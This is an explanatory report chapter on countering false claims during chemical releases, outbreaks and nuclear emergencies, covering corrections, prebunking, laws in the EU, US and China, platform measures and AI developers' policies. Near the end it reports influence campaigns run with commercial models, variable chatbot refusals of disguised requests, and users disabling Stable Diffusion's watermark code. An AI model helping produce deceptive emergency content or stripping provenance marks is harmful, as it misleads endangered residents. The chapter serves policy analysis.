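The fire service could not honestly send this message at 2:12, because it would not yet know whether the plant was leaking. It would know that it had not issued the alert, and it could say so straight away: "We did not send the 2:10 alert. We are checking the plant. Stay indoors until our next message at 2:30." Twenty minutes indoors would do most people little harm. If the false alert had told people to leave, the choice would be harder, because some of them would already be on the road.

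### How much do corrections help?

Correcting a false claim after it has spread, known as debunking, usually makes people believe it less. In 2018 Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies and found a moderate effect. A later analysis by Walter and others covered 24 studies of corrections to health misinformation on social media and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40). This means the average person who saw a correction held a more accurate belief than about 66% of those who did not.

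Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín got a less encouraging result in 2023. They combined 74 reports on science-related claims, with more than 60,000 participants, and found that corrections had an average effect of 0.19. The plausible range was −0.06 to 0.43, so the average effect might have been zero, or slightly larger than the 0.40 in Walter's later analysis. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the subject was not politically divisive, and less well on health. This suggests that a rumour about a chlorine leak would be easier to correct than one about a vaccine.

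False beliefs about unfamiliar diseases may be even harder to correct. John Carey and colleagues tested corrections in Brazil after the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016. The corrections did not reduce the false beliefs they addressed, and they made some other beliefs about Zika less accurate. Corrections about yellow fever, which Brazilians knew better, were more effective. Neither kind changed what people intended to do to protect themselves. Of all these studies, the Brazilian one is closest to a biological emergency, and its last result is the most troubling because responders need people to act on correct information.

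Studies disagree about how long the effects of corrections last. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. But when Carey and others tested COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada, the benefit had disappeared by the next survey, even among people who had seen several fact-checks. Conversation with an AI model may work better. Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans each discuss with one a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

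A correction during a gas leak has to last only a few hours, so speed and reach matter more than how well people remember it. In an outbreak, health workers will probably have to repeat the same correction for months.

### Warning people before they meet the claim

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a deceptive technique before they encounter it. As with vaccination, the idea is that exposure to a weakened version of the falsehood, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, should help people resist the full version later.

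In the largest field test, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users a short video about a manipulation technique, such as emotional language, in place of an advertisement. Within a day, they asked users to identify the technique in a headline. Among about 22,600 participants, those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The gain from one viewing was small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner, and that reminders helped the effects last longer.

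People who can recognise a manipulation technique may still believe a false message that uses it. Teaching them to distrust emotional language could also lead them to dismiss genuine warnings in an emergency, because a warning that gas is coming and can burn their lungs is bound to frighten them. A prebunking campaign for emergencies should therefore teach people how to confirm an alarming message, rather than suggest that alarming messages are usually false.

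General warnings about fakes can also make people distrust accurate information. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and similar measures on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in false statements but also made people more sceptical of true ones. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games, they found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false.

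This matters because most messages in an emergency are probably true. Suppose that a resident reads 20 messages during a leak, of which two are false, and that a general warning about deepfakes lowers the chance of believing any message by ten percentage points:

True messages newly disbelieved: 18 × 0.10 = 1.8

False messages newly disbelieved: 2 × 0.10 = 0.2

The resident loses nine true messages for every false one avoided. That could still be worthwhile if the false message told people to walk into the gas and the true ones mostly repeated each other. In general, though, the loss outweighs the benefit, as Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued from simulations in 2022.

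A specific prebunk avoids most of this drawback, and it suits claims that people make after every similar accident. After a reactor accident, someone will almost certainly tell everyone to take iodine tablets, or say that table salt works as well. A health department near a plant can explain in advance that the tablets protect only the thyroid, that salt is no substitute, and that people should wait for instructions. It can print this in the leaflet that comes with the tablets, so that people have it when they need it.

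Officials cannot rebut a specific false claim, such as "Chlorine is leaking on Mill Road", before someone invents it. For a new chemical or an unknown disease, they can predict the general form of some rumours, such as a miracle cure or a cover-up, but they may not yet know the facts that would disprove them. In both cases, they can only tell people in advance where they will publish instructions, and then correct each claim when it appears.

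Corrections can work better after people have read a false claim than before. Nadia Brashier and colleagues labelled headlines true or false before, during or after people read them. A week later, labels shown afterwards had reduced mistakes by about 25%, compared with 6% for labels shown beforehand. People may remember a correction better once they have a claim to attach it to. During a fast release, though, a timely warning is more useful than a stronger correction that arrives too late.

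### Deciding whether to answer a false claim

An agency cannot answer everything, and an answer may introduce the claim to people who had not heard it. Marelli and Diaz Garcia, in their handbook for the UN crime research institute UNICRI, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Analyse the claim. Find its source, check whether the account looks real, and trace where and when any pictures were taken.
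2. Decide whether to answer. Consider how far the claim has spread, what harm it could do, who is behind it, whether it concerns the agency's own work, whether the agency has enough facts, and whether replying would put staff in danger.
3. If the answer is yes, choose the audience, the claim and the platform, then publish the correction.

Parts of the first step are out of date. The handbook, published in December 2022, treats spelling mistakes, odd syntax and empty profiles as signs of a fake, but a language model can now write fluent posts and invent a biography for every account. The second step is less dated because it depends on a claim's reach and harm, which matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

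The two main questions in that step have different answers in two cases described earlier. The post in Oklahoma about a "level 3 hazardous materials emergency" came from an account with few followers, so a clearer second alert would have been enough. The deepfake of Uganda's former health minister closing the schools could have changed what thousands of parents did the next morning, so health officials were right to answer it.

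The risk of spreading a false claim by correcting it depends on how many people saw the claim and how many see the correction. Suppose that 20% of the people who see a false post believe it, and that a correction persuades half of those believers to drop the claim. The correction also reaches 50,000 people who hadn't seen the post, and 1% of them, or 500 people, end up believing the claim. In this case, the correction reduces the total number of believers only if more than 5,000 people saw the post.

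| People who saw the false post | Believers | Believers corrected | New believers | Net effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 450 more believers |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 fewer believers |

The 1% figure is invented and probably pessimistic. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested whether corrections spread false claims to new audiences and found little evidence that they do. Marelli and Diaz Garcia also warn of a "backfire effect," in which a correction strengthens the false belief, but they say recent evidence gives no reason to avoid debunking because of it. An agency should therefore worry more about wasting time on obscure posts than about making matters worse by answering popular ones.

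For the correction itself, they recommend the "truth sandwich," an idea from the linguist George Lakoff. It starts with a fact, warns that a false claim is coming, explains what is wrong with the claim, and ends with the fact again. If people in Harwick were sharing advice to take iodine, the fire service might write:

> Staying indoors with the windows closed protects you from the chlorine. A false message is telling people to take iodine tablets. The tablets work only against radioactive iodine, and this leak has none. Stay indoors until we give the all-clear.

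Someone who reads only the first sentence still learns what to do.

### Rumour pages and a radio programme

A rumour-control page collects such corrections in one place. FEMA opened one after Hurricane Helene in 2024, partly to answer the claim that survivors would receive only $750. FEMA explained there that this was an initial payment and that people could apply for more. The rumours continued, and FEMA briefly changed how its teams worked in parts of North Carolina after reports of threats. Such a page helps journalists and people already looking for an answer, but people who distrust the agency are unlikely to visit it.

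In Bunia, where the 2026 Ebola outbreak was initially concentrated, a local radio station broadcast corrections to people who had not looked for them. ABC News' *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026) describes a 45-minute programme that Vérité Johnson, a journalist at Radio Télévision Mont Bleu, started for this purpose. Every day at 10 a.m., health specialists gave updates and answered callers' questions. The station also played jingles about the virus throughout the day.

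The calls may have been the programme's most useful feature. IFRC's *Tool 1 CBRN Misinformation Management* (2025) tells national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies to collect and answer feedback from the public. A caller who asks whether a hospital mixes Ebola patients with people who have flu gives health workers a specific worry to deal with. One Bunia resident told reporters that hospitals did this, and concluded that the response was about money. If the complaint was true, the hospitals needed to change their practice rather than issue a correction.

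Nobody seems to have measured whether the programme changed what listeners did. The outbreak grew for months afterwards, but it might have grown faster without the programme. Better evidence that radio can work comes from a trial in Burkina Faso, where researchers randomly chose areas in which local stations would run a campaign on children's health. In the first year, clinic visits for young children in those areas rose by about a third compared with the other areas. But the campaign ran for nearly three years, and its advice was much less contentious than advice about Ebola.

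### Practising in Kyiv and Chișinău

Agencies also rehearse their responses to false claims. UNICRI's *"Krypton Vs Iron" Tabletop Exercise to Combat Disinformation Conducted in Kyiv* (2024) describes a July 2024 exercise with 38 Ukrainian experts from 20 ministries and agencies. One team played an extremist group spreading false claims about CBRN threats, and the other played a government or international organisation that had to respond in real time. Officials and fact-checkers from Moldova and Ukraine took part in a three-day exercise in Chișinău in June 2026, according to UNICRI's *Moldova and Ukraine Strengthen Crisis Communication to Counter CBRN Disinformation* (2026).

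UNICRI reports that participants in Kyiv liked the training and that both countries are "better equipped" after the training in Chișinău, but it gives no measurements for either claim. A simple test would be to time how long each team takes to publish an accurate correction, then repeat the exercise a year later.

Exercises can also give rise to rumours. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, ran one about a fictional attack with an unusual strain of monkeypox. Marelli and Diaz Garcia recount that when a real outbreak began in 2022, people shared the report on the exercise as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. Organisers can prepare a short explanation in advance.

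### The IAEA's work on nuclear emergencies

In 2019 the IAEA invited researchers to join a project on online misinformation that contradicts official safety advice in a nuclear emergency. The project was to review ways of finding and countering such claims and to produce practical guidance on correcting them. By 2023 the agency was planning another project, on AI-generated disinformation. *IAEA Research on AI Disruption of Emergency Response* (Kaiser, 2023) listed OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities as researchers, and scheduled the work for 2024 to 2027. A technical meeting was due in November 2024.

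Speakers at the June 2025 meeting in Vienna on misinformation and AI disagreed about what AI was good for. Peter Kaiser and Alice Yang presented research suggesting that chatbots could give reliable answers in many languages at any hour and build public trust. The benefits they described included more engagement on social media and a greater intention to donate, but these are weak evidence of whether people would stay indoors if told to. The consultant Philip Borremans wanted AI to monitor events and draft messages for human communicators. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, argued that AI could not solve the basic problem of explaining complicated facts quickly to frightened people.

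Rosatom preferred to train staff, and showed a simulator in which AI generates hostile comments and awkward questions and changes the scenario. It cited its experience at the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russian forces had seized the plant, so Rosatom's account of who spreads disinformation there is hardly neutral, but the case for practising under pressure does not depend on it.

The sharpest disagreement was about detection. The Internet Governance Project's representative criticised the IAEA's plan to develop AI systems to detect false information, asking who would decide what was false and what anyone would do after detecting it. The project wanted a voluntary network, modelled on how companies cooperate against spam, in which regulators, platforms, researchers and local groups would quickly repeat accurate information. This proposal follows from the project's research on propaganda about Fukushima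 and Zaporizhzhia. *From Black to White* (Han and Kuerbis), which presents some of this research, found that propagandists cite one another to make their claims seem legitimate.

A network could help spread a true message, but if all its members repeated the same mistaken reading, that reading would seem better supported than it was. The project acknowledged that a network would take years to build and suggested training with AI simulations in the meantime.

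Few results have followed the meeting. The IAEA had not published recommendations when the Internet Governance Project wrote about it that summer. In October 2025, communications teams from seven nuclear regulators used the IAEA's social media simulator to practise for an imaginary crisis. In April 2026, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency was still preparing a report on the exercise.

### Who watches for rumours in the United States?

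An agency can answer a rumour only if it hears about it. In 2025 the US government ended or cut back much of the work that might have helped. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had reported on Russian claims about American biological laboratories. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health cancelled grants for research on misinformation and vaccine hesitancy, and the CDC lost many of its communications staff. The government also gave notice that it would leave WHO, which monitors health rumours around the world.

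Most of the closed offices dealt with foreign propaganda, so they would have been little help with a local rumour about a gas leak. Their closure matters more for outbreaks, when the same false claim may appear in many states and a national team that saw it in one could warn the others. State health departments can do some of this themselves, but a small one may have no staff to spare.

Supporters of the closures argued that officials had used this work to press platforms to remove lawful opinions. That objection applies more to how officials used the information than to collecting it, since an agency can read and answer public posts without asking anyone to delete them. A deeper problem is that officials may be wrong about what counts as a rumour.

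### What if the officials are wrong?

Official errors have put people in danger. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, residents of the town of Namie fled northwest to the Tsushima district, where they stayed for several days. A government computer system had forecast that radioactive material could travel that way, but officials did not publish its results until 23 March. They doubted the forecasts because nobody knew how much material the reactors were releasing, but the direction alone would have helped people choose an evacuation route. The plant's operator, TEPCO, also avoided the word "meltdown" for two months. Its president had told staff not to use the word, according to an inquiry the company later commissioned.

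In the IAEA article *Strengthening Public Trust in Crises*, Faivre Le Cadre attributes part of the confusion at Chornobyl and Fukushima to missing and conflicting official information. This understates the problem at Fukushima, where officials withheld relevant information.

Health authorities also reversed firm statements about COVID-19. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks and said they were not effective for the general public. Five weeks later the CDC recommended face coverings. Officials had been worried that hospitals would run out, and could have said, "Masks may help, but nurses need them first." In March 2020 WHO posted, under the label "FACT," that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air, so anyone who had used the post to correct a neighbour who said this would have been wrong.

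Political leaders can also change what an agency says. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, although large studies have found no link. A resident who had learned always to trust the CDC would have had no reason to doubt the new statement.

These cases are a good argument against telling people simply to trust official sources. They are a weaker argument for ignoring official warnings during a release, because the fire service, unlike most strangers posting online, usually has gas meters. Going indoors for an hour on mistaken advice also does much less harm than staying outside in a hazardous cloud. The case for relying on officials weakens over the following weeks, once independent scientists have had time to examine the evidence and share their findings with the public.

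Faivre Le Cadre argues that officials must earn trust before a crisis by communicating regularly and consistently. Consistency alone would not have helped at Fukushima, because an agency can consistently withhold information. Officials should also make their claims easy to check. After the accident, volunteers formed Safecast, built their own radiation meters and published the readings, which residents could compare with the government's figures. A fire service could publish the time and place of each of its gas readings, so that nearby residents, journalists and university chemists could look for mistakes.

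## What do laws, platforms and AI developers require?

Correcting a false claim doesn't stop people from repeating it, so many governments also punish people who invent disasters, require companies to label AI-made content, or press platforms to slow its spread. As of December 2026, the European Union relies mostly on duties for companies, the United States on a few narrow hoax laws, and China on labels and detention.

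### The European Union's crisis powers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to public health and public security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Article 36 of the DSA adds a mechanism for crises, which negotiators included after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* explains how it works:

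1. A board on which each member state has one vote recommends action by simple majority.
2. The Commission orders one or more of the largest platforms to assess whether they contribute significantly to the crisis, limit that contribution, and report back.
3. Each platform chooses its own measures. It might change what its algorithm recommends, promote trusted information, or work more closely with organisations that report illegal content.
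4. The Commission monitors the measures, which may last up to three months, and can require the platform to review them.

A crisis means "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A pandemic or a reactor accident affecting several countries would qualify, but a leak like the one in Toledo would not. The board also could hardly have met and voted in the six hours between the city's two orders.

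The European Commission appears never to have used the mechanism. When false and violent posts spread after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the board did not exist yet. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023) instead encouraged but did not require member states to coordinate their responses. In January 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the mechanism could be activated in special cases, according to MLex's *Platforms under DSA have to assess risks for electoral processes* (2025).

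By November 2025 the European Commission was preparing a separate protocol to help EU and national authorities react faster to serious incidents. The protocol is part of a wider plan, the European Democracy Shield. Jahangir (2025), in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, argued that the Shield had "limited firepower" because it relied on voluntary measures. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, warned that the Shield could protect EU officials from dissent.

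The Commission has made more use of its ordinary powers. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly because the platform's blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

The DSA also requires platforms to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers," organisations with expertise in finding illegal content. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) finds that platforms act faster and more often on these reports, but that the flaggers must use a different reporting channel for each platform and get no extra money for the work. Many false claims in an emergency are legal, so the scheme does not cover them.

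### Marking AI-made content in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, for example with a watermark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers them too. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, describes how companies can do so.

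People who use AI in their work have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm COBALT. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

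The Italian news outlets that printed undisclosed AI-made pictures during the hantavirus outbreak would probably have to disclose them now. The disclosure duty covers only professional use, so someone who made a deepfake of a health minister at home as a prank would not have to disclose it. The video should still carry the generator's hidden mark, but Article 50 does not require platforms to look for the mark or show viewers a label. The DSA lists labelling deepfakes as one way the largest platforms might reduce risks.

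### American law on hoaxes and false speech

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI-made content to carry a label. Its federal law against hoaxes about attacks, section 1038 of title 18 of the US Code, applies whether or not the hoaxer used AI. The law makes it a crime to deliberately convey false information, in circumstances where people may reasonably believe it, if the information indicates that someone has committed or will commit one of the serious crimes it lists, such as an attack with biological or chemical weapons or sabotage of a nuclear facility. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 20 if someone is seriously injured and to life if someone dies. The court must also order the offender to repay the emergency services' costs.

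Section 1038 does not cover every false alarm. A chlorine leak from a broken valve is not an attack, so a hoaxer who invented one would probably face state laws on false reports instead. In the Columbian Chemicals hoax, the text message about toxic fumes might have fallen outside section 1038, but the video in which ISIS appeared to claim responsibility would have fallen within it. The law's coverage would have made little difference, because the hoaxers were in St. Petersburg, Russia.

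An appeals court ruled differently on two Facebook posts from the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Christopher Perez, of San Antonio, falsely claimed that someone with the virus had been paid to lick things in a grocery store. Perez received 15 months in prison under section 1038, and the court upheld the conviction in 2022. In Louisiana, Waylon Bailey joked that sheriff's deputies had orders to shoot "the infected" on sight, and added a hashtag that alluded to a zombie film. Deputies arrested Bailey under a state terrorism law. The court ruled in 2023 that the Constitution protected the joke, and a jury later awarded Bailey $205,000.

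A separate FCC rule bans transmitting the official alert tones, or an imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or certain public service announcements. In 2023 the FCC proposed fining Fox $504,000 for using the tones to promote a football programme. The rule would also apply to tones made with AI, but the FCC has mostly enforced it against broadcasters and cable networks rather than people who post fake alerts online.

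Congress could not simply ban false statements about emergencies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having won military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that speech loses protection merely because it is false. Justice Stephen Breyer's concurring opinion distinguished that law from laws against false claims of terrorist attacks and catastrophes, because the latter apply only when substantial public harm is foreseeable or very likely. On that reasoning, Congress could probably extend section 1038 to invented chemical accidents, but a law against all false health advice would be much harder to defend.

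### China's labels and detentions

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and go further than the EU's. AI services must add hidden data to the files they produce and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check for the hidden data and tell users when a post is AI-made or appears to be. People who post AI-made content must declare it, whether or not they are posting for work.

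People who invent a disaster can be punished even if they label the content as AI-generated. According to Chinese state media reports cited by Wu and colleagues, police detained a person for six days in 2026 for publishing an AI-made video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that had not happened, although the post carried an AI label. The case supports Germani and Spitale's argument that a label shows a file's origin, not whether its message is true. A driver who saw the label might still have thought the video was a reconstruction of a real collapse.

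Chinese police could detain people for spreading rumours long before generative AI existed. They can hold someone for up to ten days for deliberately spreading false reports of dangers, epidemics or disasters. More serious cases are crimes. Inventing a disaster carries a sentence of up to three years, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man accused of using ChatGPT to write a false report that a train accident had killed nine people.

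It is hard to tell how well these rules work. A Chinese campaign in 2026 removed more than 5.6 million items of illegal information and penalised about 49,000 accounts, but Wu and colleagues note that these totals cover every category in the campaign, not just AI-made content.

The table compares how the main rules would treat four kinds of post. EU countries also have their own criminal laws on false alarms, which differ considerably.

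| Post | EU-wide rules | US federal law | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made video of an invented nerve agent attack | Hidden mark, plus disclosure if the maker used AI professionally | Up to five years in prison, or more if people are hurt | Label, and usually up to five years in prison |
| AI-made video of an invented accidental gas leak | The same | Hoax law probably does not apply | Label, and detention or prison |
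| Old footage with a caption inventing a gas leak | No duty to mark or label it | Hoax law probably does not apply | Detention or prison |
| A resident's honest but mistaken report of a leak | No duty to mark or label it | Not a crime under the hoax law | No penalty in principle, because the falsehood must be deliberate |

### The amended International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the main treaty on how countries detect and report outbreaks. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added "addressing misinformation and disinformation" to the risk communication that countries must be able to carry out. The amendments do not define either term or specify a method. A government could meet the requirement by running a phone-in programme like the one in Bunia, or claim to be meeting it by arresting critics. The treaty does not give WHO the power to order anyone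 to remove a post. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, partly over fears of censorship.

The regulations also depend partly on unofficial information. Since 2007 they have allowed WHO to act on reports from non-government sources and to ask the country concerned to verify them. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service, published a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan after its staff learned of posts on Chinese social media. A government that deleted every unconfirmed report of an illness would therefore weaken the international warning system.

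### What platforms do in a crisis

Most platform measures come from the companies' own policies, which they can change quickly. In March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19. It did this with about 4,000 fact-checks, because its software could find copies of already-checked claims. The company reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it would end this fact-checking programme in the United States and use notes written by users instead.

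X already had a system of this kind, Community Notes. Users propose a note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the system, but it takes time, and in a fast emergency few raters will know the facts. During the hantavirus outbreak, The Journal found notes on some of the posts that misquoted WHO, but most of the other posts with identical wording had none. Labelling only some false posts may do some harm. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people thought the false headlines without warnings were slightly more accurate.

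Notes do work once they appear. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues found in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by about 46%. Over the whole life of a post, however, the cut was only about 12%. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how late the notes were:

12% ÷ 46% ≈ 26%

About three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time readers could see the note. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) cites research in which half of the engagement with a viral post could come in less than two hours. If half of the remaining engagement came in each two-hour period, a note that appeared after six hours would miss 87.5% of the total.

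Labelling content as AI-made can be faster than fact-checking it because no one has to verify the claim. Wu and colleagues report that in May 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling realistic videos it detects as AI-made if the uploader has not disclosed that they are. This depends on detection tools, which miss many fakes, and someone near a chemical plant could not tell from the label whether to leave.

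Platforms also promote official sources. By mid-2020 Facebook had directed more than 2 billion people to information from health authorities, and more than 600 million had clicked to learn more. This is one of the few measures that reach people who have not seen a false claim. But it does little good until the authority has published something, and a link to a national health agency doesn't much help someone who needs to know which streets are in the path of a gas cloud.

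Paying accounts for views works against these efforts. X announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn money. But this rule leaves most copies of a claim eligible because they have no note, and some of the hantavirus posts without notes came from accounts eligible for payment. Beaty suggests suspending payments for all unverified posts that spread rapidly during an emergency. This would probably do little to stop people who post for political reasons or as a joke, but it would remove the financial reward for guessing before anyone knows the facts.

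### What AI developers forbid, and what they find

The large AI companies forbid most of the uses that would worry an emergency planner. Google's policy bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about harmful health practices. Anthropic's policy bans false or misleading information about medicine, health and science. The companies enforce such rules by training models to refuse, scanning requests and closing accounts. The tests of chatbots with disguised requests showed that refusals vary greatly between products.

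Several companies also publish reports on misuse. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, in May 2024, described five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The campaigns used OpenAI's models to write comments, translate articles and invent biographies for fake accounts. OpenAI rated none of them above the second level of a six-level impact scale, meaning that they had not reached many real people outside their own networks. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some that ran scams or cyberattacks. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political accounts. These accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts had gone viral.

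These influence campaigns mostly concerned elections, wars and national politics. Because they were slow and persistent, they were easier to detect than a person who asks for one false evacuation notice and never returns. The reports are also a poor measure of how common misuse is, because a company sees only what happens on its own service and decides which cases to publish.

A chatbot can give false information without anyone breaking a platform's ban on deliberate deception. During the Pacific tsunami alerts in July 2025, for example, X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled, according to Beaty.

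Downloadable models are the main limit on what developers can control. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer cannot see the requests, refuse them or close an account. A licence can forbid misuse, but enforcing it would require finding the user and taking them to court. The AI Act's marking duty also covers free and open-source systems, but users can often switch off the code that adds the mark. In the original version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they could do this by changing one line of code. Controls on hosted services still deter people who lack the skill or patience to set up their own model, probably including many pranksters.

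### Should governments be able to slow false content?

People who want stronger emergency powers argue that speed matters more in a disaster than in ordinary debate, and that platforms already decide what to promote. Beaty wants other countries to adopt a version of the EU's mechanism. In his "crisis mode," platforms would slow the spread of posts containing certain words in the affected area, put official alerts at the top of searches, and make users click through a warning before reposting unverified content. Platforms would not delete posts under these measures, and the restrictions would end with the emergency.

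Opponents doubt that officials would use such powers only in real emergencies or would know which information was true. In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations objected to the first draft of the EU mechanism, which let the Commission declare a crisis alone and set no time limit. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the mechanism would permit "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression." The final law added the board's vote and a three-month limit. DSA Observatory still considers the definition of a crisis too broad, partly because the mechanism can apply to a threat that has not yet caused harm. It also asks who will decide which information is reliable.

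The best-known example of the danger comes from Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat that seven patients had SARS. They had COVID-19, which a closely related virus causes, so Li's warning was sound even though he named the wrong disease. Police reprimanded Li and made him sign a statement admitting to false comments. In late January an article from China's Supreme People's Court suggested that the public might have been better off believing such "rumours", since people might have worn masks and avoided crowds. Li died of COVID-19 in February, and the police later withdrew the reprimand.

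Platforms have made similar mistakes, although these did not lead to detentions. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the COVID-19 virus. It stopped in May because governments and scientists were again investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. The company had been removing one side of a legitimate, unresolved dispute.

Supporters of emergency powers can fairly reply that the EU's mechanism is very different from a police reprimand, because it applies to companies, lets them choose the measures, and does not make lawful statements illegal. But slowing posts could still lead to deaths if it hid genuine warnings. If chlorine were drifting towards a street that officials had not warned, a resident might post, "Strong smell of bleach on Canal Street, my eyes are burning." A filter that slowed every unverified post containing "bleach" or "chlorine"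 would delay that warning along with the hoaxes, and the fire service might learn of the cloud later. A crisis mode would therefore at least need to let responders see every post.

Some measures against false information do much more harm than others when officials are wrong. If a platform puts a mistaken official alert at the top of the page, residents can still read their neighbours' posts. If it suspends payments to users, an honest witness loses a few dollars. If it hides posts, or if the police arrest the people who wrote them, nobody may learn of the mistake until much later. This is a good reason to agree on the milder measures in advance, so that they can start within minutes, and to require much stronger evidence before anyone removes a post. Punishing deliberate hoaxes about attacks is easier to justify, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards.

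### Experts disagree about what to try first

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, asked 54 specialists to rate the threat from different kinds of AI-made content and the remedies. On a seven-point scale, the specialists rated video the greatest threat in politics (6.31) and text the greatest in health (5.80, compared with 5.13 for video). Loth and colleagues conclude that the two fields need different remedies and suggest starting with proof of origin for political videos, and with labels and better medical fact-checking for health claims.

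The specialists agreed less about priorities. They thought all five remedies in the survey could help, and average scores ranged from 4.57 for technical detection to 5.24 for government regulation.

| Remedy | Chose it as most effective | Chose it as least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 30% | 15% |
| Media literacy | 26% | 24% |

When they ranked the five remedies from first to last, the average positions ranged only from 2.98 to 3.28. Random ranking would have given each remedy an average of about 3.

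The agreement about health and politics is weaker than the paper's subtitle suggests. The conclusion is based largely on the threat ratings, and in health the plausible ranges for text, images, audio and video all overlapped. Only about 12% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and none was based in Africa or Latin America, so the survey is a poor guide to an Ebola outbreak in the DRC. It also measured opinions about threats and did not test how well any remedy works.

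EU guidance already treats politics separately. In November 2026 the Commission published draft updates to its advice for platforms on protecting elections, focusing on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have issued similar guidance for outbreaks or chemical releases, and one set of health guidance might not suit both. Medical fact-checkers can spend days on a false cure for Ebola, but a false evacuation order is more like the voice-cloning frauds that the specialists worried about in finance. For those frauds, Loth and colleagues recommend better ways of checking who is speaking.
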